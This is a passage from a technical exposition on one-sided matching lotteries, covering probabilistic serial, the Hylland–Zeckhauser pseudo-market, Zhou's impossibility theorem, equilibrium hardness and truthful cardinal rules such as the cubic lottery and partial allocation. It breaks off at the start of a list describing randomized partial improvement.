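Probabilistic serial has a much better guarantee for Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' utilities. Garg and colleagues prove that no lottery achieves more than ln n + 1 times the Nash welfare of probabilistic serial. The bound holds even if the agents' utilities are not on a common scale.

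The proof uses the same fact about timing. An agent's expected value under probabilistic serial is at least t/n times its value for the t-th item to run out. For any other lottery, define an agent's *multiple* as its expected value from that lottery divided by its expected value from probabilistic serial. If the other lottery gives the agent the t-th item with probability p, that item adds at most p·n/t to the agent's multiple.

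The probabilities of each item add up to 1 over all agents, so the sum of the n multiples is at most

n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

The average multiple is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is at most ln n + 1. The ratio of the two Nash welfares is the geometric mean of the multiples, which is never larger than their average, so the same bound applies to the ratio.

The bound also limits how far the rule can be from ex-ante efficiency. If the average multiple is at most 5.2, as it is for 100 agents, no lottery can give every agent more than 5.2 times its current expected value. The table compares the worst factors for the two measures, with unit-range values for the total:

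| Agents | Best total ÷ rule's total, worst case | Best Nash welfare ÷ rule's Nash welfare, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 707 | 14.4 |

The guarantee depends on the items being desirable. Garg and colleagues show that when agents divide unpleasant tasks and eat the least unpleasant ones first, the corresponding efficiency factor can be as large as n/4, and never exceeds n if every task is at least somewhat unpleasant.

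### Why the sum and the product disagree

The instance with identical rankings in the third section shows the difference. Take 100 agents, 14 of them flexible. Agent i likes the first i items for i up to 14, and the other 86 agents like only item 1. Probabilistic serial gives every agent a 1/100 chance of every item. The best alternative gives items 2 to 14 to agents 2 to 14 and holds a draw for item 1 among the other 87 agents.

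| | Probabilistic serial | Best alternative | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 2 to 14, each | 0.02 to 0.14 | 1 | 50 down to 7.1 |
| The other 87 agents, each | 0.01 | 0.0115 | 1.15 |
| Total | 1.91 | 14 | 7.3 |
| Geometric mean | | | 1.6 |

The alternative is the best lottery by both measures, but it raises the total by a factor of 7.3 and the geometric mean by a factor of only 1.6. Eighty-seven agents gain 15 per cent each, and thirteen gain far more. The geometric mean gives all agents' multiples equal weight, so the 87 small gains keep it low. The ratio of the totals is also an average of the multiples, but it weights each agent by its expected value under probabilistic serial. Agent 14 has 14 times the weight of an agent who wants only item 1, and the agents with the extra weight gain the most.

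Probabilistic serial looks good on the product because it guarantees nearly every agent a value proportionally close to what it could get. A few agents can still do very badly. In *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching*, Abebe, Cole and colleagues compare what each agent gets with its value in the Nash bargaining solution, the lottery that maximises the product of the agents' gains over a blind draw. They prove that every ordinal rule, including probabilistic serial, can leave some agent with only a fraction of order 1/n of that value.

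An instance they use against random priority shows how this can happen. Agent 1 values only item 1, and every other agent i values item 1 at 1 and item i at almost 1. Under probabilistic serial, all n agents share item 1, so agent 1 gets it with probability only 1/n. Giving agent 1 the item outright would multiply that agent's expected value by n and reduce the others' only slightly. But in a large group this barely changes the geometric mean of the agents' expected values.

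### A loss that every agent shares

In *Approximate Efficiency in Matching Markets* (2017), Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues call a lottery *γ-approximately efficient* if no other lottery raises every agent's expected value by a factor of γ. Garg and colleagues credit them with showing that probabilistic serial can fall short of efficiency by a factor of order ln n, so the logarithm in the bound is necessary.

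The following instance has such a loss. All 1,024 agents rank the 1,024 items in the same order, and they form eight groups of 128. Members of group 1 value the first 2 items at almost 1 and all others at almost 0. The number of items valued at almost 1 doubles with each group, reaching 256 for group 8. Probabilistic serial gives everyone a uniform lottery over the items, so the expected value is about 1/4 for a member of group 8 and about 1/512 for a member of group 1.

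In another allocation, group 8 gets items 129 to 256, group 7 gets items 65 to 128, and so on down to group 1, which gets items 1 and 2. Each member of group 8 is then certain to get an item it likes, which quadruples its expected value. Expected value also quadruples for members of groups 2 to 7, and it rises by a factor of 8 for members of group 1. The upper bound for 1,024 agents is 7.5.

The factor of 4 is half the number of groups. Since each group likes twice as many items as the one before, the number of groups can grow roughly like the logarithm of the number of agents, and the loss grows with it.

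### When there are many copies of each item

Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima proved in 2010 that the outcomes of random priority and probabilistic serial converge as the number of copies of each item grows. Random priority can be run by having each agent arrive at a random time between 0 and 1 and take its favourite available item. With many copies, each kind of item runs out at almost the same time in every draw. An agent's chance of getting a kind is then the length of time during which that kind is its favourite among those left, which is also the amount of it the agent would eat under probabilistic serial.

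The four-agent example shows how quickly the gap closes. Suppose there are q copies of each item and of each agent. Under probabilistic serial, agents never get their second choice. Under random priority, their chance of getting it falls as q grows:

| Copies of each item | Agents | Chance of second choice under random priority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 400 | 1.0% |

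Wang and colleagues point out that, because the two rules converge, random priority's ordinal inefficiency disappears in the limit, and so does the incentive to lie under probabilistic serial. Garg and colleagues also cite Kojima and Manea's result that, for an agent with given values, reporting honestly under probabilistic serial is optimal once there are enough copies of each item.

But convergence does not remove the loss from ignoring the strength of preferences. Suppose we make 100 copies of each agent and each item in the first section's three-agent example. All 300 agents have the same ranking, so both rules give each of them a one-in-three chance of each kind of item and still achieve only 72 per cent of the best total.

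The number of kinds of item limits the proportional loss. If there are m kinds with equally many copies, the proof by Garg and colleagues gives a factor of ln m + 1 for Nash welfare (about 2.1 for three kinds), however many agents there are. Since the two rules converge, random priority comes within nearly the same factor when m is fixed and there are many copies of each kind.

If the number of kinds is not capped, adding agents and items does not by itself reduce the welfare loss. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues find in *Raffles* that standard ordinal rules can lose arbitrarily much cardinal welfare even with a continuum of agents. In the instance with eight groups, with 100 copies of every agent and item, each of the 102,400 agents still gets at most a quarter of the expected value they could have had.

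## The pseudo-market of Hylland and Zeckhauser

Random priority and probabilistic serial lose welfare because they use only rankings. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a rule that uses agents' values for the items in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979). Each agent receives one unit of artificial money, which is worthless elsewhere, and spends it on chances of receiving items. The organiser looks for prices at which the agents' purchases add up to exactly one unit of each item, then draws a random matching that gives each agent the chances they bought. Agents report only their values, and the organiser computes the prices and purchases.

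### Prices and purchases

An equilibrium of this pseudo-market consists of a price for each item and a table of chances that meet three conditions:

- Every row and every column of the table adds up to 1.
- No agent's lottery costs more than 1. The cost of a lottery is the sum of each item's price multiplied by the agent's chance of getting it.
- No affordable lottery is worth more to the agent than the one it buys, and no equally good lottery is cheaper.

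Hylland and Zeckhauser used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium always exists. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) extends the proof to agents whose preferences over lotteries do not follow expected value and may even be cyclic. An organiser can always rescale the prices so that the cheapest item is free.

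In the three-agent example, A values the items at 1, 0.9 and 0, and B and C value them at 1, 0.1 and 0. The market clears at prices of 2, 1 and 0. An agent who spends its whole budget at these prices must buy equal chances of items 1 and 3, because any chance of the expensive item must be balanced by an equal chance of the free one. If x is the chance of each, the agent gets item 2 with probability 1 − 2x.

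A's expected value is then x + 0.9(1 − 2x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, so A does best with x = 0 and buys item 2 with certainty. For B and C it is x + 0.1(1 − 2x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, so each buys a half chance of item 1 and a half chance of item 3. No agent gains by leaving money unspent, since spending it to move some chance from item 3 to item 1 always raises the agent's expected value. The purchases add up to one unit of each item.

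This is the coin-toss allocation of the first section, with a total of 1.9. The lottery that random priority produces, with x = 1/3, also costs 1, so all three agents could have bought it, but they all prefer something else. The example is close to one of Hylland and Zeckhauser's own. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) retell theirs in *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme*, with values of 100, 10 and 0 for two agents and 100, 80 and 0 for the third.

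The pseudo-market also produces the better allocation in the previous section's instance with eight groups of agents, if each agent values every item it likes at 1. Items 129 to 256 cost 1 each, items 65 to 128 cost 2 each, and the price doubles with each earlier block, reaching 64 for items 1 to 4. The other items are free. Every agent gets at least four times the expected value it gets under probabilistic serial.

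### Why the outcome is envy-free and efficient

All agents have the same budget and face the same prices, so each could have bought any other agent's lottery. No agent therefore prefers another's lottery to their own, whatever their values.

Ex-ante efficiency follows from adding up costs. Suppose another table were at least as good for every agent and better for some agent. The agent who is better off would have bought its new lottery if it could, so that lottery costs more than 1. For every other agent, the new lottery costs at least as much as the old one, because the agent already had the cheapest of its best lotteries. The new table would therefore cost more in total than the old one, which is impossible because both hand out one unit of each item and so cost the sum of all the prices.

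The proof fails if agents may buy lotteries that cost more than others they like equally well. Suppose A values both of two items at 1, B values only item 1, and the prices are 2 and 0. B buys half of each item. If A does the same, the market clears, but A could have taken item 2 for free and left item 1 to B. If A must choose the cheapest of its best lotteries, it takes item 2, and the market clears with item 1 at a price of 1.

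### Efficiency is not the highest total

The three-agent market has a second equilibrium, with prices of 30/11, 3/11 and 0. Each item's price is now proportional to its value to B and C, so they are indifferent between all the lotteries that use up their budgets. Item 2 is very cheap relative to its value to A, so A buys a 19/27 chance of it and spends the rest of its budget on an 8/27 chance of item 1. B and C split the remaining chances equally.

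| | Random priority | Prices 2, 1, 0 | Prices 2.73, 0.27, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Agent B | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Agent C | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Total | 1.37 | 1.90 | 1.66 |

Both equilibria are efficient and envy-free. In the second, A gets the entire gain over random priority, and total welfare is only 88 per cent of the best. An organiser therefore needs a way to choose between equilibria, but choosing by total welfare is difficult. Chen and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether the best equilibrium reaches a given total or falls short of it by about half a per cent.

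Even the best equilibrium can have low total welfare. In the third section's simpler unit-sum instance with 100 agents, ten specialists each want only their own item, and the other 90 agents value each of those items at 0.1. The market clears when each of the ten items costs 10 and the rest are free. Every agent then buys a 10 per cent chance of an item it likes. The specialists expect 0.1 each and the others 0.01 each, for a total of 1.9. Giving the specialists their items would yield 10. The outcome is still efficient, because the 90 agents value nothing else and would lose from any change that helped the specialists.

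A short argument shows that honest reports always secure a total of the same order as random priority's guarantee. Let v be the best total, and let each agent's target be its item in a matching that achieves v. An agent can buy its target with a chance equal to the smaller of 1 and 1/p, where p is the price, and fill up with the free item. The agents have n units of money between them, so the prices add up to at most n. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

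expected welfare ≥ v²/(2n).

The total is also at least 1 under both unit-range and unit-sum, because each agent can afford a uniform draw from all the items. Together, the two bounds guarantee a share of at least 1/√(2n), or about 7 per cent for 100 agents. In the specialists' instance the share is 19 per cent, and in large markets of the same kind it is about 2/√n. Using the reported values therefore doesn't improve the order of the guarantee, even if every agent is honest.

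### How agents gain by misreporting

Suppose again that B's value for item 2 is 0.6 instead of 0.1, while A and C have the same values as before. If B claims that item 2 is worth 0.8 to it, the prices move in its favour:

| | B reports 0.6 | B reports 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of item 1 | 15/8 | 5/3 |
| Price of item 2 | 9/8 | 4/3 |
| A's expected value | 0.800 | 0.675 |
| B's true expected value | 0.533 | 0.550 |
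| C's expected value | 0.533 | 0.600 |

When B reports its preferences honestly, it spends seven eighths of its money on item 1. If it exaggerates how much it likes item 2, that item becomes more expensive and item 1 becomes cheaper. B then has to buy more of item 2 than it really wants at the new prices, but it still gains 3 per cent. A loses 16 per cent because it was buying item 2.

Abebe and colleagues warn that the incentives to misreport are strong, especially in small markets. But in a large market, one agent has little influence on prices. With eight or more copies of every agent and item, the same lie by one B leaves the prices at 15/8 and 9/8, and B gains nothing. Yinghua He and colleagues proved in 2018 that the pseudo-market is truthful in this large-market sense.

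### Zhou's theorem

No other design can remove the problem completely. Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that with three or more agents, no rule can be both truthful and ex-ante efficient while giving agents with identical values equal expected values. With two agents and two items, random priority has all three properties because only the agents' rankings matter.

For three agents, the conflict appears when all of them value the items at 1, 0.2 and 0. Two facts drive the argument.

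Under a truthful mechanism, if an agent's value for item 2 rises by a tiny amount and the other reports stay the same, the agent's expected value must rise by that amount multiplied by its chance of getting item 2. Otherwise an agent with one of the two values would gain by reporting the other.

In an efficient allocation, no agent holds chances of both items 1 and 3 while another agent who cares less about item 2 holds a chance of it, because the two could both gain by trading.

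Now let δ be a tiny amount.

- With identical values, each agent expects 1.2/3 = 0.4.
- Raise A's value for item 2 to 0.2 + δ. A can't receive item 2 for certain, because that would be worth only about 0.2 to it and it could get about 0.4 by reporting its old value. Some of item 2 therefore goes to B or C, so A can't hold chances of both items 1 and 3. A lottery over items 2 and 3 would be worth too little, so A gets items 1 and 2 only. To be worth about 0.4, the mixture must be a quarter of item 1 and three quarters of item 2. B and C share the rest and still expect 0.4 each.
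- Raise B's value to 0.2 + δ as well. On the way up, B cares more about item 2 than C does, so B gets the whole quarter that A leaves. B's expected value therefore rises by at most δ/4, to 0.4 + δ/4.
- Now reach the same valuations by another route. If all three agents value item 2 at 0.2 + δ, each expects 0.4 + δ/3. Lower C's value to 0.2. Efficiency leaves C with no chance of item 2, so C's expected value does not change and consists entirely of a chance of item 1. A and B have identical values and split the remaining welfare equally, which gives each of them 0.4 + δ/3.

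B would have to expect both 0.4 + δ/3 and no more than 0.4 + δ/4, which is impossible. An organiser must give up one of the three properties. Random priority lacks ex-ante efficiency, and the pseudo-market lacks truthfulness.

### Why equilibria are hard to compute

At given prices, each agent can find their best lottery by solving a small linear program, but finding the prices is harder. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria*, suggest that this difficulty may be the main reason pseudo-markets are not more common.

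One obstacle to computing an equilibrium is that it may involve irrational numbers. Vazirani and Yannakakis (2020), in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets*, found a market with just four agents and four items whose only equilibrium has irrational prices and chances. They also gave a fast algorithm for the case in which each agent uses only two different values, as when agents mark items as acceptable or not.

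Approximate equilibria are also hard to find. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks like a power of 1/n. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for the whole class, and nobody has found one.

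Their proof builds a market that imitates a threshold game. The game is played on a network where each node has a number between 0 and 1. A node's number must be 0 if the numbers feeding into it add up to clearly more than 1/2, and 1 if they add up to clearly less. In the market, each node becomes a group of agents and items in which one price can vary within a narrow range, and its position in that range encodes the node's number. Further agents buy from the groups of two connected nodes, so that a higher price at one lowers demand at the other. If outside demand for a group's items is low, some are left over and the price falls to the bottom of the range. If it is high, the price rises to the top. Any approximate equilibrium therefore gives a solution of the game.

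Research in 2026 settled most of the remaining questions:

- Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even if all agents choose from the same three values, such as 0, 1/2 and 1. A form that offers only "no", "maybe" and "yes" is therefore already enough to make it hard.
- Braverman and colleagues proved hardness for some constant error, assuming a conjecture about circuits in which a small fraction of the gates may fail. OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, so the assumption is no longer necessary.
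- Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, showed that finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game.

Liu and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of about 0.076 when values lie between 0 and 1. Each agent spends at most 1.076 and gets within 0.076 of the best expected value it could buy with a budget of 1. The previous best error was 1/e, or about 0.37. An error of 0.076 is modest for an agent who expects 0.5, but it makes the guarantee useless in the 100-agent market above, where nobody expects more than 0.1.

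### Doing without prices

An organiser might not care about prices and only want a lottery that is both envy-free and ex-ante efficient. Each property is easy to get alone, since a blind draw is envy-free and the matching with the highest total value is efficient. Caragiannis, Hansen and Rathi (2023) proved in *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* that the problem of finding a lottery with both properties is in PPAD, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of agents.

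Tröbst and Vazirani (2024), in *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets*, proved that the general problem is PPAD-hard, because a method for solving it would also find approximate equilibria of the pseudo-market. Their reduction copies every agent and item many times, adds a few items that everyone values twice as much as anything else, and links each pair of original agents by a chain of new agents whose values change in tiny steps from one agent's to the other's.

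Any efficient lottery in the enlarged market maximises some weighted sum of expected values. From the weights, one can compute prices and individual budgets at which each agent's lottery is the best it can buy. Because of the extra items, no agent has everything it wants, so more money always helps. Two agents with identical values must therefore have identical budgets, or the poorer one would envy the richer.

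Neighbours in a chain have almost identical values and therefore almost identical budgets. Small differences could add up over a long chain, but Tröbst and Vazirani show that the budget can change at no more than about 2n² places along it, however many agents it contains. All the budgets are thus nearly equal, and averaging over the copies gives an approximate equilibrium of the original market.

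### Two workable substitutes

Relaxing either property slightly makes the problem tractable. One option is to maximise Nash welfare, the product of the agents' expected values. The result is ex-ante efficient, because any change that helped one agent without harming the others would raise the product. Tröbst and Vazirani show that no agent values another's lottery at more than twice its own, and that no agent can more than double its expected value by lying. Algorithms can come as close to the maximum as desired in polynomial time, and in practice they handle markets with thousands of agents.

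An exchange argument explains the factor of 2 for envy. Suppose agents i and j swap a tiny fraction ε of their lotteries. Let r be i's value for j's lottery divided by its value for its own, and let s be the same ratio for j. The swap changes i's expected value by a fraction ε(r − 1) and j's by a fraction ε(s − 1). The product of expected values is already at its maximum, so these fractions can't add up to more than zero, and r + s ≤ 2. Neither ratio can therefore exceed 2, and if one agent envies another, the second does not envy the first.

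Two agents and two items are enough to reach the limit. Agent 1 values the items at 1 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 0.5. The product of their expected values is highest when agent 1 gets item 1 for certain, and agent 2 then values agent 1's item at twice its own. This result depends on where zero is set on each agent's scale. If agent 2's values were 1 and 0 instead, which describes the same choices between lotteries, a coin toss would give the highest product. The Nash bargaining solution of the previous section does not depend on where zero is set.

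Alternatively, the organiser can require envy-freeness and accept some inefficiency. Garg and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an envy-free lottery such that no other lottery would multiply every agent's utility by more than e^(1/e), about 1.44.

Maximising Nash welfare among the envy-free lotteries achieves this guarantee, which can be proved using the pseudo-market. Suppose another lottery gives an agent something that costs c at the equilibrium prices. If c is at most 1, the agent could have bought it, so the agent gains nothing. If c is more than 1, the agent could have bought a fraction 1/c of it, so the agent's expected value rises by a factor of at most c. The costs add up to at most n over all agents. Under that limit, the geometric mean of the gains is greatest when a share 1/e of the agents each have c = e and the others gain nothing, which gives e^(1/e).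 The equilibrium is envy-free, so the envy-free lottery with the highest Nash welfare is also within this factor of the maximum.

In the three-agent example, both substitutes choose the coin-toss allocation, which has total welfare 1.9. Neither can guarantee a better order of total welfare than random priority, because the specialists' instance limits the welfare of any envy-free lottery. A similar limit applies to maximum Nash welfare on that instance, because no agent envies another by more than a factor of 2, so each gets at least about half the value of a blind draw.

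### When agents misreport

The pseudo-market and its substitutes compute their outcomes from agents' reports, which may be false. To account for strategic misreporting, researchers study a rule's Nash equilibria, which are sets of reports in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The *price of anarchy* is the largest ratio, over all valuations and equilibria, of the best possible total welfare to the total welfare in equilibrium.

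Christodoulou and colleagues prove that under unit-sum every rule, whether it uses rankings or values, has a price of anarchy of at least order √n. Their proof divides the agents into √n groups. All agents value all items almost equally, but the members of group j value item j very slightly more than the other items. In any equilibrium, at least one member of each group gets that group's item with a chance of at most 1/√n, since the √n members share it.

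Now suppose that this member of each group really values only its group's item, at 1. The same reports are still an equilibrium. The agent was indifferent between all the other items, so its report already gave it the highest chance of that item it could get. With 100 agents, each of the ten changed agents gets its item with a chance of at most 10 per cent, so together they expect at most 1. The other 90 together get about 0.9. The best matching yields almost 11.

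The argument applies to the pseudo-market as well as to ordinal rules. When agents with weak preferences have the same reason to seek an item as agents with strong ones, reports of preference strength are unreliable.

Random priority and probabilistic serial both match the bound, so neither loses more than a factor of order √n in any equilibrium. Random priority has equilibria in which agents lie, but when values are distinct, the lies do not affect the outcome because every agent still gets its favourite remaining item.

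Probabilistic serial needs a proof because lies do change its outcome. Suppose an agent changes its report to put its target item first. Christodoulou and colleagues show that the item then lasts at least a quarter as long as it did before. The agent eats the item for that whole time, so if it gains nothing by switching, it must already expect a value of at least a quarter of the item's original running time multiplied by its value for the item. The previous section's timing argument then shows that the total in equilibrium is at least v²/(8n). The total is also at least 1, because any agent could switch to an honest report. The guaranteed share is therefore at least about 0.35/√n, half of what the rule guarantees when everyone is honest.

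Deterministic rules do much worse, with a price of anarchy of order n² under unit-sum and order n under unit-range. For the unit-sum case, suppose all agents rank the items identically and value them almost equally. Number the items from best to worst, and number the agents so that agent i gets item i in some equilibrium. Now suppose instead that every agent i after the first values almost nothing but item i − 1. Agent i could not get any of the items before i when it preferred them all to item i, so it still can't, and the same reports remain an equilibrium. With 100 agents, the total value is at most about 0.02, while moving agents 2 to 100 up one item would yield about 99. The rule that picks the matching with the highest reported total does just as badly.

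The pseudo-market has a safe strategy, since an honest report always secures an agent the value of a blind draw. The third section's argument about rules with a safe strategy holds in every equilibrium, so even the best equilibrium loses a factor of order √n on the specialists' instance. Christodoulou and colleagues describe a rule without a safe strategy that avoids this limit. It picks one agent at random, gives that agent its favourite item, and distributes the rest using only that agent's report. The chosen agent doesn't care who gets the other items, so in the best equilibrium its report can lead to a nearly ideal matching, and the loss is only a constant factor. But other equilibria of the same rule lose a factor of order n.

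## Truthful rules that use reported values

Without money, a truthful rule can take account of how strongly agents feel if an agent who makes a stronger claim on one item gives up some chance of getting others. The simplest example, with one agent and three items, leads to a rule for three agents that guarantees more total welfare than any ordinal rule. For large groups, truthful rules can't improve the order of the welfare guarantee, but they can protect individual agents far better.

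### The cubic lottery

Suppose an agent values its first, second and last choices at 1, a and 0. Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed a lottery for this case, which Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call the *cubic lottery*. The agent reports its ranking and the number a, and the lottery gives it

- its first choice with probability (6 − 2a³)/8,
- its second choice with probability (1 + 3a²)/8,
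- its last choice with probability (1 − 3a² + 2a³)/8.

| Reported a | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

To check that honesty is best, let a be the agent's true value for its second choice and r the number it reports. Its expected value is

(6 − 2r³ + a(1 + 3r²))/8.

The derivative of the agent's expected value with respect to r is (3/4)·r·(a − r). This is positive when r is below a and negative when r is above a, so the expected value is highest at r = a. An agent with a = 0.5 expects 0.828 if it is honest, 0.813 if it reports 0 and 0.75 if it reports 1. Lying about the ranking doesn't help either. For every r, the agent is most likely to get the first item on its list and least likely to get the last, so a false ranking only shifts probability to items the agent likes less.

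When the agent raises its report slightly from r, its chance of getting its second choice rises, and its chance of getting its first choice falls by r percentage points for each percentage point gained. This trade benefits the agent as long as r is below a, its real value for the second choice, so the agent does best by reporting a.

The price has to start at zero, which makes the lottery wasteful. An agent who cares only about its first choice gets it just three times in four, even though no other agent wants it. If the lottery gave such agents their favourite for certain, it could not vary the other agents' chances as much.

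An agent's possible reports give it a menu of lotteries, and under a truthful rule the honest report must always lead to the best one for that agent. Ordinal rules offer short menus because three items have only six rankings, so a wide range of values for item a leads to the same lottery. According to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), a rule varies continuously with the values and makes honesty strictly best when its menu is strictly convex, meaning its boundary has no straight edges.

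### Why the rule needs chance

Deterministic rules have much less freedom to use reported values. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, study rules that may give an agent several items. They prove that if no agent values two different bundles equally, the outcome of a deterministic, truthful and non-bossy rule depends only on how each agent ranks the possible bundles. If the rule is also neutral, agents must pick in a fixed order, each taking a fixed number of items. This second result also requires that the permitted valuations do not depend on the items' names and include those of agents who care about one item above all others, then about a second, and so on.

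When each agent gets one item, the first result follows from the same argument as Svensson's theorem. An agent who changes its reported values but not its ranking keeps the same item, and so does every other agent, so the allocation depends only on the rankings.

Each condition in the theorem matters. A bossy rule could give agent 1 its favourite item and use agent 1's reported values to decide who gets the rest. The rule is truthful because agent 1 doesn't care about the other items and everyone else's report is ignored, but its outcome depends on the reported values. A random rule can also be truthful and use reported values. Two agents with the same ranking of the items can rank lotteries differently, so a rule can give them different lotteries without either wanting to switch.

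As a result, the cubic lottery is truthful only in expectation, whereas random priority is truthful for every order of agents. Suppose the organiser draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives the agent its first choice if the number is below the lottery's probability for that choice. An agent with a = 0.5 who knew that the number was 0.73 would claim a = 0, because that would raise the probability from 0.719 to 0.75.

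### A better guarantee for three agents

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use the cubic lottery in a *hybrid rule* for three agents. The organiser orders the agents at random. The first agent gets an item from the cubic lottery, the second takes its favourite of the two that remain, and the third gets the last one. The rule is truthful for the same reason as random priority, since reporting honestly is also the first agent's best choice in the cubic lottery.

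In the three-agent example, A values item 2 at 0.9, and B and C each value it at 0.1. When A goes first, it receives item 2 with probability 43 per cent, whereas under random priority it would always take item 1. When B or C goes first, it receives item 2 only 13 per cent of the time.

| | Random priority | Hybrid rule | Best matching, with a toss between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
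| Agent B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Agent C | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.90 |

All three agents gain, and the rule's share of the best total rises from 72 to 76 per cent. The hybrid rule achieves 73 per cent in the limiting case where random priority's share falls to two thirds.

The ratio of 0.699 in the third section comes from this rule, while the best ordinal rule achieves 2/3. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues obtained the 0.699 figure numerically. They treated agents and items symmetrically, which reduced the problem to a small number of combinations of rankings. For each combination, they used standard non-linear programming software to look for the three middle values that minimise the rule's share.

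The improvement in the worst case is about 5 per cent, and the hybrid rule does worse than random priority on easy instances. Suppose each of three agents values only its favourite item and all the favourites differ. Random priority achieves the maximum total value of 3. If the rankings are 1, 2, 3 for A, 2, 3, 1 for B and 3, 1, 2 for C, the hybrid rule yields only 2.44. The hybrid rule is also not ex-post efficient, because it can give item 2 to A, item 3 to B and item 1 to C, when a three-way exchange would give everyone their favourite.

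The same approach works in voting. In *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013), Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Peter Bro Miltersen use another of Feige and Tennenholtz's lotteries, one with quadratic probabilities, to outperform every truthful ordinal rule for three candidates. They note that nobody had yet characterised all the truthful voting rules that use values.

### Making agents pay with their own chances

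The hybrid rule uses only the first agent's values, and only to decide that agent's own lottery. A rule for larger groups should weigh the agents' claims against each other. Maximising Nash welfare does this, but it isn't truthful. Tröbst and Vazirani show that an agent can nearly double their expected value by lying, using an example of the following kind.

Suppose 100 agents each receive one item, and 99 of the items are good and one is bad. Agent 1 values each good item at 2 and the bad one at 1. The other agents value each good item at 1 and the bad one at 0. Nash welfare is highest when agent 1 gets the bad item, which is worth 1 to it. If agent 1 instead reports the same values as the others, all 100 agents get an equal chance of a good item, and agent 1's expected value rises to 1.99.

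The *partial allocation* rule removes the incentive to lie by taking back part of what each agent receives. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, designed it for divisible goods such as computing resources. For lotteries it works as follows:

1. Find the lottery that maximises Nash welfare.
2. For each agent, find the lottery that would maximise the Nash welfare of the others if that agent were absent.
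3. Let f be the product of the others' expected values in the first lottery, divided by the product of their expected values in the second. The agent keeps a fraction f of each of its chances and loses the rest.

The fraction f measures how much harm the agent's presence does to the others. An agent who harms nobody keeps everything.

The rule is truthful because an agent ends up with f times its expected value in the first lottery, which equals the product of all the agents' expected values in that lottery divided by a number that its report cannot affect. The agent therefore wants this product, calculated with its true values, to be as large as possible, and the rule maximises that product if the agent reports honestly.

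In the example above, if agent 1 is honest, it harms nobody and keeps its bad item, worth 1. If it lies, its presence lowers each of the other 99 agents' value from 1 to 0.99. It therefore keeps only 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent, of a lottery worth 1.99 to it, so lying now gives it 0.74 instead of 1.

The fraction f never falls below 1/e, or about 37 per cent. As in the previous section's exchange argument, percentage gains and losses can't add up to more than zero when Nash welfare is at its maximum. If an agent leaves, it loses 100 per cent, so the gains of the other n − 1 agents add up to at most 100 per cent. The harm is greatest when they all gain equally, and then

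f = 1/(1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1),

which is 1/2 for two agents and falls towards 1/e as n grows. When every agent wants the same single item, f is exactly this low.

For divisible goods, Cole and colleagues prove that no truthful rule for n agents can guarantee each one more than (n + 1)/(2n) of its value in the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, a bound that approaches one half as n grows. In their proof, each agent values a different special item very highly and mildly values a large stock of ordinary items. An agent with no special item must receive a large share of the stock, because nobody else strongly wants it. A truthful rule must therefore give a lot to an agent who has a special item but could pretend not to want it. All n agents can be in this position at once, and there isn't enough to satisfy them all.

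### Why some agents would be left with nothing

Partial allocation discards part of each agent's chances of getting items and gives nothing in return. In the three-agent example, Nash welfare is highest when A gets item 2 while B and C toss a coin for items 1 and 3. If A were absent, B and C would share items 1 and 2, and each would expect 0.55 instead of 0.5. If B were absent, C would get item 1 for certain, and its expected value would double.

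| | Value at highest Nash welfare | Fraction kept | Value kept | Chance of no item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 17% |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Agent C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Total | 1.90 | | 1.24 | |

The penalties lose more welfare than the use of values gains, so the total is below the 1.37 that random priority yields. They also leave B and C without an item half the time. Abebe and colleagues consider this unacceptable in a housing problem, where some agents would be homeless while houses stood empty. The organiser can't hand out the discarded chances afterwards, because the penalties would no longer deter agents from lying if they expected to get something good back.

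### Sampling half of the agents

Abebe and colleagues solve this by making the penalty a uniformly random item instead of nothing. Their rule, *randomized partial improvement*, first guarantees each agent such an item and then uses partial allocation to improve on it. Guaranteeing items to all agents at once would leave none for improvements, so the rule starts with half of the agents and uses the full set of items.

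With 100 agents and 100 items, the rule works as follows:

1. It draws 50 agents at random.
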